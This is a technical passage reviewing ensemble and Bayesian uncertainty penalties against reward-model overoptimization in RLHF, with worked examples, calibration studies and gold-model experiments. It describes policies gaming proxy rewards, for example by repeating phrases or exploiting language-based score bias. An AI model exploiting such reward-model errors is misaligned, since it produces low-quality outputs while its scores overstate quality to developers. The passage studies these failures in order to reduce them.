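Suppose that the center of a response is too high by b, so that p is centered on r\* + b. (This leaves aside the center's variation between training runs.) In the formula, adding b to every possible reward multiplies e^(−r/β) by e^(−b/β). That factor comes out of the expectation, and the logarithm turns it back into +b:

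r̃ = r\* + b − s²/(2β) in the normal case.

The bias passes through unchanged, whatever the shape of p. *RASR* lists this property, translation equivariance, among the axioms that define the usual families of risk measures. The mean, the minimum and the standard-deviation rule also have it, so switching among them does not remove the bias.

A more powerful adversary may not help either, because Q can only redistribute probability among rewards that have nonzero probability under p. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this the blind spot of the entropic value-at-risk. If five members score a response between 1.9 and 2.2, the exact formula cannot go below 1.9, even if the true reward is zero. A normal distribution has no such floor, but lowering its mean by d requires d²/(2s²) nats. In the earlier example of raters who favor a confident tone, the posterior mean was 20 spreads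 from the true value, so reaching it would take 200 nats, or k = 20.

What matters for selection is the difference between two responses. Under the standard-deviation rule, B's lead over A is

(r\*_B − r\*_A) + (b_B − b_A) − k(s_B − s_A).

A bias shared by all responses to a prompt cancels when those responses are compared, just like the arbitrary per-prompt constant in the scores. Equal spreads also cancel, so a penalty can change the order of two responses only if their spreads differ.

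A penalty can offset a center bias b only if the spread s grows with the bias. Suppose s = s₀ + g·b, with s₀ and g constant. With penalty weight k, the penalized score is r\* + (1 − kg)·b − k·s₀, so choosing k = 1/g removes the bias. This requires the spread to be smaller where the bias is negative. If the spread instead widens for responses that the ensemble underrates, the penalty lowers their scores further.

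### Three responses

In this example, the ensemble scores three responses to one prompt. A is good, and the ensemble scores it correctly. B and C are worthless, and the ensemble overrates each by 1.6 points, but its members' scores differ only for B.

| Response | True reward | Center | Spread | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
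| C | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Without a penalty, B and C tie for first. At k = 1, A moves ahead of B, but C still leads A by 0.6 points, and it keeps that lead at every k because A and C have equal spreads. If all three are candidates, the penalty doesn't help, because the optimizer returns C and the user still gets a response worth zero.

Now suppose the ensemble reports only half of each spread, so 0.1 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for C. At k = 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.15, so B beats A again. Doubling k to 2 restores the earlier scores of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.4 for C. A is ahead of B again, but C still beats both.

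The correction for halved spreads depends on the rule. When the penalty is k times the spread, the k at which A overtakes B doubles, from 0.86 to 1.71. Under the variance rule, every variance falls to a quarter, so w has to rise fourfold, from 0.78 to 3.1. With the minimum, the only way to be more cautious is to train more members, about 15 instead of four by the normal approximation.

### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

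If every spread is too narrow by the same factor, developers can compensate with a larger k. They don't need to know the factor, because they can try several values of k and keep the one that gives the best responses. Hahami and colleagues suspect that the freely tuned weight in the variance rule has been compensating for miscalibrated spreads in this way. If the weight is set to 1/(2β), it can no longer be tuned to compensate, so the spreads have to be accurate.

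No value of k can correct the ranking if the spreads are in the wrong order. With spreads of 0.1 for B and 0.2 for A, B's lead would be 0.6 + 0.1k, so a larger penalty would make the mistake worse. Even spreads in the right order may help little if they are nearly equal. With spreads of 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B, A overtakes B only when k exceeds 12, and at that size small accidental differences in spread would decide most other comparisons.

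Errors in the scale of the spread can also lead to ranking errors during optimization. Suppose the spread is accurate for ordinary responses but four times too narrow for the unusual ones that the optimizer finds. A penalty weight k tuned on ordinary responses is too small for the unusual ones, and a k large enough for the unusual ones penalizes ordinary ones too much.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) evaluates uncertainty penalties by how well they correlate with a learned model's true error, measured using a simulator. Multiplying a penalty by a constant doesn't change this correlation, so it mainly reflects what tuning k cannot fix. In a simulated hopping task, the ensemble's variance followed the true error most closely. Those were errors in predicting a robot's motion, and shared mistakes in human ratings may behave differently.

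Disagreement among several heads on one frozen language model can miss some changes in the features. If the heads are linear, each is a vector of weights on the same features, and a model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of them, according to Liu and colleagues. Disagreement depends only on how the vectors differ from their average, and for five heads those differences span at most four dimensions. A change in the features at right angles to all four leaves the disagreement unchanged, however large the change. The center can still rise along such a direction, and a penalty on disagreement makes the optimizer favor these directions over others.

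An and colleagues prove a related result for neural networks that estimate the value of an action. If the networks agree on a familiar action and their gradients there are nearly the same, then there is at least one direction in which they also agree on nearby unfamiliar actions. The penalty on those actions is therefore small. An and colleagues used this result to explain why their ensemble needed so many networks.

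### When a penalty is guaranteed to work

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a sufficient condition. Their theorem covers sequences of decisions, but the argument is short for a single choice. Let Γ(y) be the penalty on response y, and suppose that it is at least as large as the center's absolute error on every response. Let ŷ be the response with the highest penalized score and y\* the truly best one. Then

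r\*(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ m(y\*) − Γ(y\*) ≥ r\*(y\*) − 2Γ(y\*).

The first and last steps use the condition on Γ, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest penalized score. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best response. Large uncertainty about bad responses does not affect the bound.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between options that a dataset covers unequally. Suppose the dataset contains 100 trials of each of ten options worth 1 and a single trial of an option worth 0, and each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest average picks the worthless option about 12% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each average reduces this to about 0.2%. The averages have no center bias, and the standard errors correctly show which average is unreliable.

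The condition of Jin and colleagues concerns total error, including any center bias. In the three-response example, k·s covers the error on every response only when k is at least 8. At k = 8, the penalized scores are −0.6 for A, −5.6 for B and 0 for C, so C still wins. The theorem holds, but it only guarantees a loss of at most 3.2 points, when only one point was at stake. A useful guarantee would require a penalty that is large on C and small on A, but this ensemble's spread does not distinguish the two. *MOPO* (2020), a method for planning with a learned model, likewise needs an error estimate that bounds the model's error everywhere before its penalized reward gives a reliable lower bound.

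### The cost of caution

A large penalty also rejects good responses that are unfamiliar. If C is replaced by a response D with a true reward of 2, a center of 2 and a spread of 0.9, D beats A as long as k is below 1.43, and A beats B once k is above 0.86. Any k between those values gives the right order. At k = 2, A scores 0.6 and D scores 0.2, so a penalty meant to be cautious causes the user to lose a full point of quality.

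As k grows further, the centers matter less, and eventually the response with the smallest spread is chosen. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the same two extremes for planning. A planner with no penalty exploits errors in its model, while one with an infinite penalty ignores the reward and stays close to the data, which amounts to imitation if the data came from an expert.

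If the center were a correct posterior mean, as Smith and Winkler recommend, any penalty that changed the choice, however small, could only lower the expected true reward. An ensemble's mean usually lacks the shrinkage of a correct posterior mean. A penalty can supply some of that shrinkage, but only where the spread reflects the error.

### How a KL penalty differs

The KL term in reinforcement learning does not depend on the spread, so it gives some protection even against errors that the members share. Suppose the center's error averages zero over the reference policy's responses and has the thin tails assumed in the best-of-n bound, with the same v. Then the calculation behind the entropic value-at-risk, with the signs reversed, shows that the center's average error over the responses of a policy within D nats of the reference is at most √(2vD).

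For the five-member ensemble, with an error variance v of 0.72 and D at two nats, the bound is 1.7 points. Developers usually don't know v, but they can still tighten the bound by reducing D. Halving D lowers the bound by 29%.

The drawback of a KL penalty is that it discourages good and bad departures alike. An and colleagues raise this objection to methods that keep an agent close to its data, because these rule out unfamiliar actions whether or not they are good. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) raise it against best-of-n methods that keep the overall distribution of selected responses near the original one. Their method instead subtracts a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score, which can spare a good unfamiliar response if its estimate is low.

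A KL penalty also cannot correct the order of the centers. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability. The exact optimum for the unpenalized centers then gives A 13% probability at λ = 0.5 and 31% at λ = 5. A's probability never exceeds its original one third, however large λ becomes, because A has the lowest center.

Adding the uncertainty penalty with k = 1 at λ = 0.5 raises A's share from 13% to 19% and cuts B's from 43% to 16%. Most of B's lost probability goes to C, whose share rises from 43% to 65%. The policy becomes slightly better on average, but it more often produces the error that all members share.

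## Measurements on fixed test sets, without optimization

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the spread is larger on responses whose reward the center overestimates. Researchers can look for this pattern without training a policy by checking the reward model's predicted winners and its spread against the labels on held-out comparisons.

### Disagreement and error in summarization

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the first direct test on language reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They made each ensemble member from a copy of the same small pretrained language model, gave it a new, randomly initialized output layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member trained on its own random half of 92,858 comparisons. They tested the ensemble on another 50,719 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and on 2,284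 comparisons of news summaries to measure the effect of a change of domain.

The predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. Low accuracy made this easier to achieve. The largest model agreed with the raters on only about 65% of the comparisons, so calibration required an average confidence of only about 65%.

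Calibration against human labels also mixes the ensemble's uncertainty about the correct probabilities with randomness in the raters' choices. To separate the two, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the true ones. They sampled new labels from this "oracle" and trained new ensembles on part of the relabeled data. They measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and its disagreement as the variance of its members' probabilities.

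The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the highest of any ensemble. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. When the researchers repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one with the most disagreement, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

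This spread ranks errors poorly, but the correlation does not show how much of the error is center bias, because even an unbiased ensemble with the right spread can have a correlation this low. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and typically 2.3 times as large on one half of the comparisons as on the other (a ratio picked to fit the data), and the ensemble's spread matches the typical error size on both halves. The expected rank correlation is then 0.24 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Both values are low because the spread gives only the typical size of an error, and the error on any one comparison is partly random. The correlation rises with ensemble size because the variance of three scores is a very noisy estimate, with a standard error as large as the variance itself.

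An ensemble whose members share most of their error could produce the same two figures. A rank correlation also cannot reveal a spread that is too narrow everywhere by the same factor. The KL divergence is positive whether the ensemble overrates or underrates a summary, so it cannot reveal a center that is consistently too high or too low. One could have measured that bias directly by drawing many fresh sets of labels from the oracle, retraining on each set, and comparing the average center with the oracle's answer. Even then, any bias the oracle had learned from the raters would count as truth.

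Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members are too similar because they all start from one pretrained model. Training each member on a different half of the data made no significant difference. They suggest that thousands of members might be enough, but in the example above, thousands would still leave the correlation at 0.36.

Newer evidence from next-token prediction supports their suspicion. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split the error of an average ensemble member into a "visible" part, which pooling the members removes, and a remainder, which includes the errors that members share. They also trained small models that shared part of their training before branching off with different data orders. Models that branched later disagreed less, and the decline followed a simple power law. Reward models fine-tuned from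 one checkpoint branch very late, but an experiment on next-token prediction doesn't measure the size of the effect on rewards.

The opposite combination occurs in the robotics study *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, where ensemble disagreement ranked the errors well, but the spread was already smaller than the error after a single predicted step. On the published model, rescaling the spread by a single factor corrected the coverage of intervals of one standard deviation, but not of two.

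### Calibration of predictions and bounds

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under one procedure:

| Method | What varies |
|---|---|
| Small-head ensemble | 20 two-layer networks on top of one frozen language model |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of small added weights (LoRA adapters) throughout the language model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random dropout patterns in one fine-tuned language model |
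| Laplace posterior | the weights of a linear head on a frozen language model |

The dropout version computes the reward for a response as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before. It has no scoring head.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from either the general-purpose Qwen 3 models or the Skywork models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models by another team on some 26 million comparisons. They tested on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with one better and one worse response, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

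Each method produces an interval around its score, such as m ± 2s. The bottom of y's interval and the top of the interval for y′ give a lower bound on the plausible probability that y beats y′. *RewardUQ* calculates two calibration errors, one for predictions and one for these bounds. For predictions, it sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean prediction and its actual share of wins. For bounds, it bins the comparisons by lower bound and counts a gap only if the mean lower bound exceeds the share of wins.

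In the main calibration analysis, which used Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had a prediction error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across all settings, the prediction error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The worst exception was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, where the bound error rose sharply.

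The Laplace posterior ranked first in most settings but behind the small-head ensemble on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered a great deal, especially for the two methods that leave the language model frozen. These did far better starting from a Skywork reward model than from a general-purpose model, where they fell behind the two methods that adjust the model's internal layers. Starting from an existing reward model is sensible for accuracy, but every ensemble member then inherits any errors that model learned from its 26 million comparisons.

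A reward model can have a low calibration error of this kind and still have both failures. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of winning for every comparison in a bin, but the true chance is 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half. The true chances average 70%, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the model's score difference is 0.85 throughout, which is 1.35 below the correct value of 2.20 in the first half and 0.85 above the correct value of 0 in the second. If length distinguishes the two halves, an optimizer can exploit the overestimate, which the binned average does not show.

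The bound error never penalizes an interval for being too wide, since a lower bound of zero can't be too high. It also penalizes intervals that are too narrow surprisingly little. If a model reports no spread, its bounds equal its predictions. The prediction error is then the sum of the overestimates and the underestimates. *RewardUQ* counts every comparison in both directions, so the two sums are equal, and the bound error is exactly half the prediction error. For example, a model with a prediction error of 0.02 would get a bound error of 0.01 without any uncertainty estimate.

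To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* uses another measure, which calls a preference confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With w for the share of correct preferences, the score is

(confident and correct)/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong)/((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where the numerators are shares of all comparisons. Very wide intervals now cost something, because a model that is never confident scores zero. But a model with no spread that picks the better response 90% of the time would score 0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1. A good ranking can therefore come mainly from an accurate center.

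*RewardUQ* deliberately did not optimize a policy, in order to study the uncertainty estimates separately from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning. Its results indicate which methods predict held-out preferences well, but not which would slow overoptimization.

### How much of the spread is offset

The overlap rule compares intervals around individual scores, so it matters whether those intervals include the arbitrary constant that each member may add to all scores for a prompt. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured how much these constants can contribute to the spread of scores. They scored RewardBench comparisons with ten reward models, then calculated the variance across models of the better response's score, which includes the constants, and of its lead over the worse response, which does not.

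| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the lead | Share common to both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if both responses' scores have the same variance V. If the scores have correlation c across the models, the lead has variance 2V(1 − c), and c is the share of the variance that the two responses have in common.

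On reasoning prompts, the models' scores had a spread of about 2.2 points on a 20-point scale, while the better response's lead over the other had a spread of only 0.3. If each interval extends two spreads on either side of the score, the better response needs a lead of 8.7 points before the intervals stop overlapping, even though the models agree on the lead to within about 0.6 points. Most of the apparent uncertainty is unrelated to which response is better, so *RewardUQ* pulls the scores of each pair toward zero during training.

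The ten models are not fully independent, because they are linear heads on the same frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, all trained on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. Nine of them trained for only half an epoch, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random initial weights.

The variance on reasoning prompts can be small even if the heads rank those responses incorrectly. Each head calculates one response's lead over the other as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. If the frozen model represents a correct solution and a subtly wrong one almost identically, every head will give them almost the same score, and the variance across heads will be small. Banerjee and colleagues compare the heads with one another here, not with the true labels, so the low variance could reflect either correct rankings or a shared failure to distinguish the responses.

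### Correlated errors across model families

If ensemble members with a common origin share errors, the obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. Most evidence on how well this works comes from general language models that answer questions or judge responses, not from models trained to output a reward.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

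More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. According to the regression for the second leaderboard, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points. This makes it harder to build an ensemble that is both accurate and diverse by choosing the best model from each company.

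Two models can agree on a wrong answer without any common training, because some wrong options are tempting. Two correct models would also both be marked wrong if the answer key had an error. Tempting options still cause shared errors that averaging would keep. Only errors in the answer key would make the measured correlation too high.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges. In the main experiment, the judges labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have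 been wrong on about 0.02%.

Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 RewardBench comparisons, which are much closer to what a reward model does. The error correlation was 0.44 and the effective size was 1.99. The panel chose the better response 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. All nine judges leaned toward whichever response was labeled A, despite an instruction to ignore the order. This shared bias can't fully explain the correlation, because the first task had no such order and its correlation was nearly as high.

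Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective size of 1.93, smaller than the full panel's. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The correlation is probably higher for numerical scores. If a judge gives the wrong verdict whenever a normally distributed error passes some threshold, a correlation of 0.44 between verdicts requires a correlation of at least 0.64 between the underlying errors. In a nine-member ensemble with that correlation and individual errors of typical size 1, the spread would be about 0.60 and the center's typical error 0.82. The spread would fall noticeably but not dramatically short of the total error, so a test of average interval width could easily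 miss the gap.

Lower correlation also brings less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 20%, the first term is 4%. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more diverse partner accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the joint rate rises to 9.5%.

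Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and used a simple linear classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

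### Responses that optimization seeks out

In all these studies, the responses or claims were fixed before any model judged them. An optimizer selects responses by their scores, and this selection changes which errors matter.

The phrase described earlier, which occurs in one response in 1,000 and which every ensemble member overrates by ten points, has a 49% chance of being absent from all 716 responses (358 pairs) in RewardBench's chat category. In a very large test set, about one comparison in 500 would include it. Even if the model were as wrong as possible on all of those comparisons, they would add at most 0.002 to the prediction error, which *RewardUQ* found to range up to about 0.1. Best-of-1,000 would still return a response containing the phrase for most prompts.

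Testing on a new domain only partly substitutes for optimizing against the reward model. Gleave and Irving used summaries of unfamiliar news texts, but they did not search for summaries that the ensemble would overrate. Developers could add responses from earlier optimization runs to a test set, which would catch errors that a new reward model shares with the old one but miss errors unique to the new model, which the next policy could still learn to exploit.

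Pairwise tests also omit comparisons that an optimizer makes all the time. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). Most accuracies on pairs within a language were above 90%, but when the researchers used the same score cutoff for every language, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. One model scored the same poor answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

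Both responses in a test pair are in the same language, so the shift is constant for the prompt and cancels. If a policy can choose its language, the eight points could outweigh a real difference in quality. Zhou and colleagues warn of this but did not train a policy. They also translated the prompts along with the responses, so a Ukrainian answer to an English question might not get the same bonus.

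## Optimization experiments where the true reward is known or simulated

A fixed test set contains few of the responses that an optimizer would pick. To see what happens on those responses, researchers have to run the optimizer and track the true reward during optimization. They can do this if a gold model supplies the true reward, or if the task is artificial and its rules define the reward exactly.

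### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters, and other runs used proxies with 7 million or 1.3 billion. The five proxies in an ensemble differed only in their random seeds. They used the gold model's labels unchanged in some runs and flipped a quarter of them in others.

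Coste and colleagues optimized four scores: a single proxy, the ensemble mean, the minimum, and the variance rule, usually with w = 0.5. For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They saw no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance rule, whether or not the labels were noisy. The mean did equally well with clean labels but was overoptimized with noisy ones. The clean-label result is weaker evidence, because they found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise.

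Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the variance rule only reduced it without a KL term. Adding a KL term with a weight of 0.01 stopped it and barely lowered the gold score. With a single proxy and noisy labels, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. A single proxy reached its best final gold score at 0.01, although it still overoptimized at that weight, while the mean did best at 0.1. The ensembles also remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, and they still helped with 35% of the labels flipped.

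The amounts of optimization in the two settings are hard to compare. Best-of-12,500 corresponds to at most 8.4 nats of KL divergence, while the plots for reinforcement learning extend to 150 nats. However, Coste and colleagues estimate the reinforcement learning values by averaging half the squared log ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, which is accurate for small changes but can be far too high for large ones. If the log ratio were 10 for every response, the KL divergence would be 10 nats, but the estimate would be 50.

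In best-of-n, all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. Win rates avoid that problem. They give the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer gets a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer, so 50% means no improvement. With noisy labels, they came out as follows:

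| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance rule | PPO, mean | PPO, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging improves the center and the penalty uses the spread, so the table roughly separates their contributions. In best-of-n, averaging alone accounts for most of the gain. The same holds for the 44-million-parameter proxies, where the mean won 57.8% of comparisons and the variance rule won 58.2%. The penalty matters more in reinforcement learning, where it accounts for nearly all of the gain for the smallest proxies. A likely reason is that best-of-n chooses among ordinary responses, while a policy in training can keep moving toward text on which even the average is wrong.

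Few applied systems allow this comparison. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that chooses lists of items to show users and subtracts an ensemble's disagreement from its mean score as a penalty. The paper compares a single reward model with the ensemble, but the whole scoring pipeline changes between the two, so the results can't isolate the effect of the penalty. According to the paper, the penalty also doesn't correct bias shared by all members.

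### Why the pattern points to member-specific error

When Coste and colleagues optimized a policy against each of the five proxy reward models separately, some runs overoptimized and others did not. The proxies had the same pretrained model and the same data, so the difference must come from the random seeds. An error common to all five proxies would have caused every run to overoptimize. Validation loss did not predict which runs would overoptimize, since the run using the proxy with the highest loss did not, while others using proxies with lower losses did.

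The difference between the scoring rules leads to the same conclusion. A bias that all members share shifts the scores from the mean, the minimum and the variance rule by the same amount. So if the minimum or the variance rule prevents a decline that the mean allows, the members must disagree about the responses involved.

The researchers also tracked that disagreement directly. As PPO optimized the mean, the variance between members nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold, compared with only about 20% under the variance rule (w = 0.1). Arbitrary per-prompt constants can hardly explain the growth, because they stay the same whatever the policy writes. The policy that optimized the mean was moving toward responses that some members scored much higher than others did.

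Label noise increased the disagreement even though all five members saw the same flipped labels. A network that trains on wrong labels for five epochs can partly memorize them, and how it does so depends on its starting weights and the order of the data. Some of the damage from the noise therefore differed between members. The rest was shared, but it belongs to Var(m) rather than to the center bias b because it depends on the particular training sample.

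None of this shows that the shared error was small. Gao and colleagues observed that the true reward can keep rising while the score overstates every gain, so a curve that doesn't decline rules out only heavy-tailed errors or errors that grow as responses become more unusual.

The overoptimization that remained in reinforcement learning without a KL term could have come from errors shared across the ensemble or from an uncertainty penalty too weak for the size of the spread. Retraining the whole ensemble on fresh comparisons and rescoring the same responses would have helped separate these explanations, but Coste and colleagues varied only the seeds on a given dataset.

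Their design was also insensitive to a spread that was too narrow by the same factor everywhere. They chose w = 0.5 because it gave the best gold scores, and tuning w this way can compensate for that error. Most reasonable values of w worked well, which is reassuring for developers who have no gold score for tuning, but it also means that the results provide little evidence about whether the spreads had the right size.

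### What labels from one gold model exclude

The gold score can't be used to detect a bias that the gold model learned from its own human raters, and flipping labels at random doesn't reintroduce such a bias. Suppose the gold model scores response A above response B. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, A wins 75% of the time in the training data, and with unlimited data the best-fitting lead for A is log 3, or 1.1 points. The noise changes the size of the lead but not its sign, whereas human raters' preference for confident wrong answers could reverse the sign.

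Sample answers from the study illustrate the difference. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance rule did not repeat themselves like this, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. It is less than 15 miles south of downtown. A policy of this size may not have learned the distance. Still, if the gold model doesn't penalize such mistakes, the gold score won't reflect them.

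Shared errors that come from missing data do show up in the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried to reduce them in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, but after each round of PPO they collected gold labels on the newest policy's responses, trained a new proxy and optimized again. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization tended to shrink over the rounds, and pooling the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data. Every variant still overoptimized slightly after four rounds.

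New labels on the policy's own responses can correct the center even where all members of an ensemble would agree on a wrong score. The error that remained after four rounds may be due to the proxies' small size, or to new errors that each policy found after the last round of labeling.

### A spread added to an unchanged center

An ensemble both changes the center and adds a spread. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested Laplace-LoRA, a method that leaves the center unchanged. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter proxy with LoRA adapters, then fitted a Laplace posterior to the adapter weights.

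The center m is the ordinary score of the trained proxy. To get the spread, the method treats the reward as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. Let g be the vector of slopes, which gives the change in the response's reward for a small change in each adapter weight, and let Σ be the posterior covariance of those weights. Then

s² = gᵀΣg.

This has the same form as the Laplace spread for a linear head, with the slopes g in place of the features z.

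The rest of the setup followed Coste and colleagues, including the 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall at very large n. Subtracting either k·s or k·s² reduced the overoptimization. The two penalties performed about equally well, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at lower KL divergence. The penalties grew as n increased, which means the selected responses had larger spreads.

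This is clearer evidence for the value of a spread than an ensemble can give. The center was the same with and without the penalty, so the whole improvement in gold score must come from the spread. The responses the proxy overrated must also have tended to have larger spreads, or the penalty could not have moved selection away from them.

It is unclear whether those errors came from center bias or from chance in a single training run. A penalty can reduce either kind if the spread is larger where the overestimate is larger. If the spread had ranked responses badly, the experiment could have revealed it, because the penalized curves would have shown no gain. As with the ensembles, the experiment could not have detected a uniformly narrow spread, because Yang and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 30, and a larger k makes up for a narrower spread.

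At the high end of that range, the standard-deviation rule hurt the gold score more than the variance rule did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the variance is the better measure, because the same k produces a different penalty under each rule. For a spread of 0.3 and k = 30, the standard-deviation rule subtracts 9 points and the variance rule subtracts 2.7.

The most extreme case of overoptimization in the paper by Yang and colleagues came from reinforcement learning. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy named none and ended in a long string of phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The proxy model scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that Laplace-LoRA also helps in reinforcement learning, where it reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. They give no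 numbers there, so this claim is weaker evidence than the best-of-n results.

### Averaging posteriors as if they were independent

Yang and colleagues also combined several Laplace-LoRA models into an ensemble, which improved the results further. Their formulas treat the members as independent. If member j has variance s_j² and the members are independent, their average has variance

(s₁² + … + s_J²) / J².

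With equal variances, this is a single member's variance divided by J. It shrinks as developers add members, whether or not the errors do. The table compares it with the actual error variance of the center when each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.65. The last column divides the center's typical error by the spread from the formula.

| Members J | Variance from the formula | Actual error variance | Typical error ÷ spread |
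|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 5.7 |

Independence is a particularly doubtful assumption for posteriors fitted to the same comparisons. A posterior's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so dividing the variance by five implies five times as much data, when all five models were trained on the same 46,000 comparisons.

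The formula also leaves out disagreement between the centers. If two members score a response at 4 and 0, each with a spread of 0.5, the average is 2 and the formula gives a spread of 0.35. Treating the two posteriors as equally likely alternatives would add the variance of the centers to the average of the members' variances, giving a spread of 2.06. This spread doesn't shrink toward zero as members are added.

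If every response had the same correlation between members, the shrinkage would only be an error of scale that a larger k would correct, and developers would just have to retune k when they changed the number of members. But the correlation may well differ between responses. Suppose that five members each have an error variance of 1 on response A, with a correlation of 0.1, and an error variance of 0.8 on response B, with a correlation of 0.9. The center's actual error variance is 0.28 on A and 0.74 on B. The formula gives 0.20 for A and 0.16 for B, so B gets the smaller penalty at any k, even though its score is less reliable.

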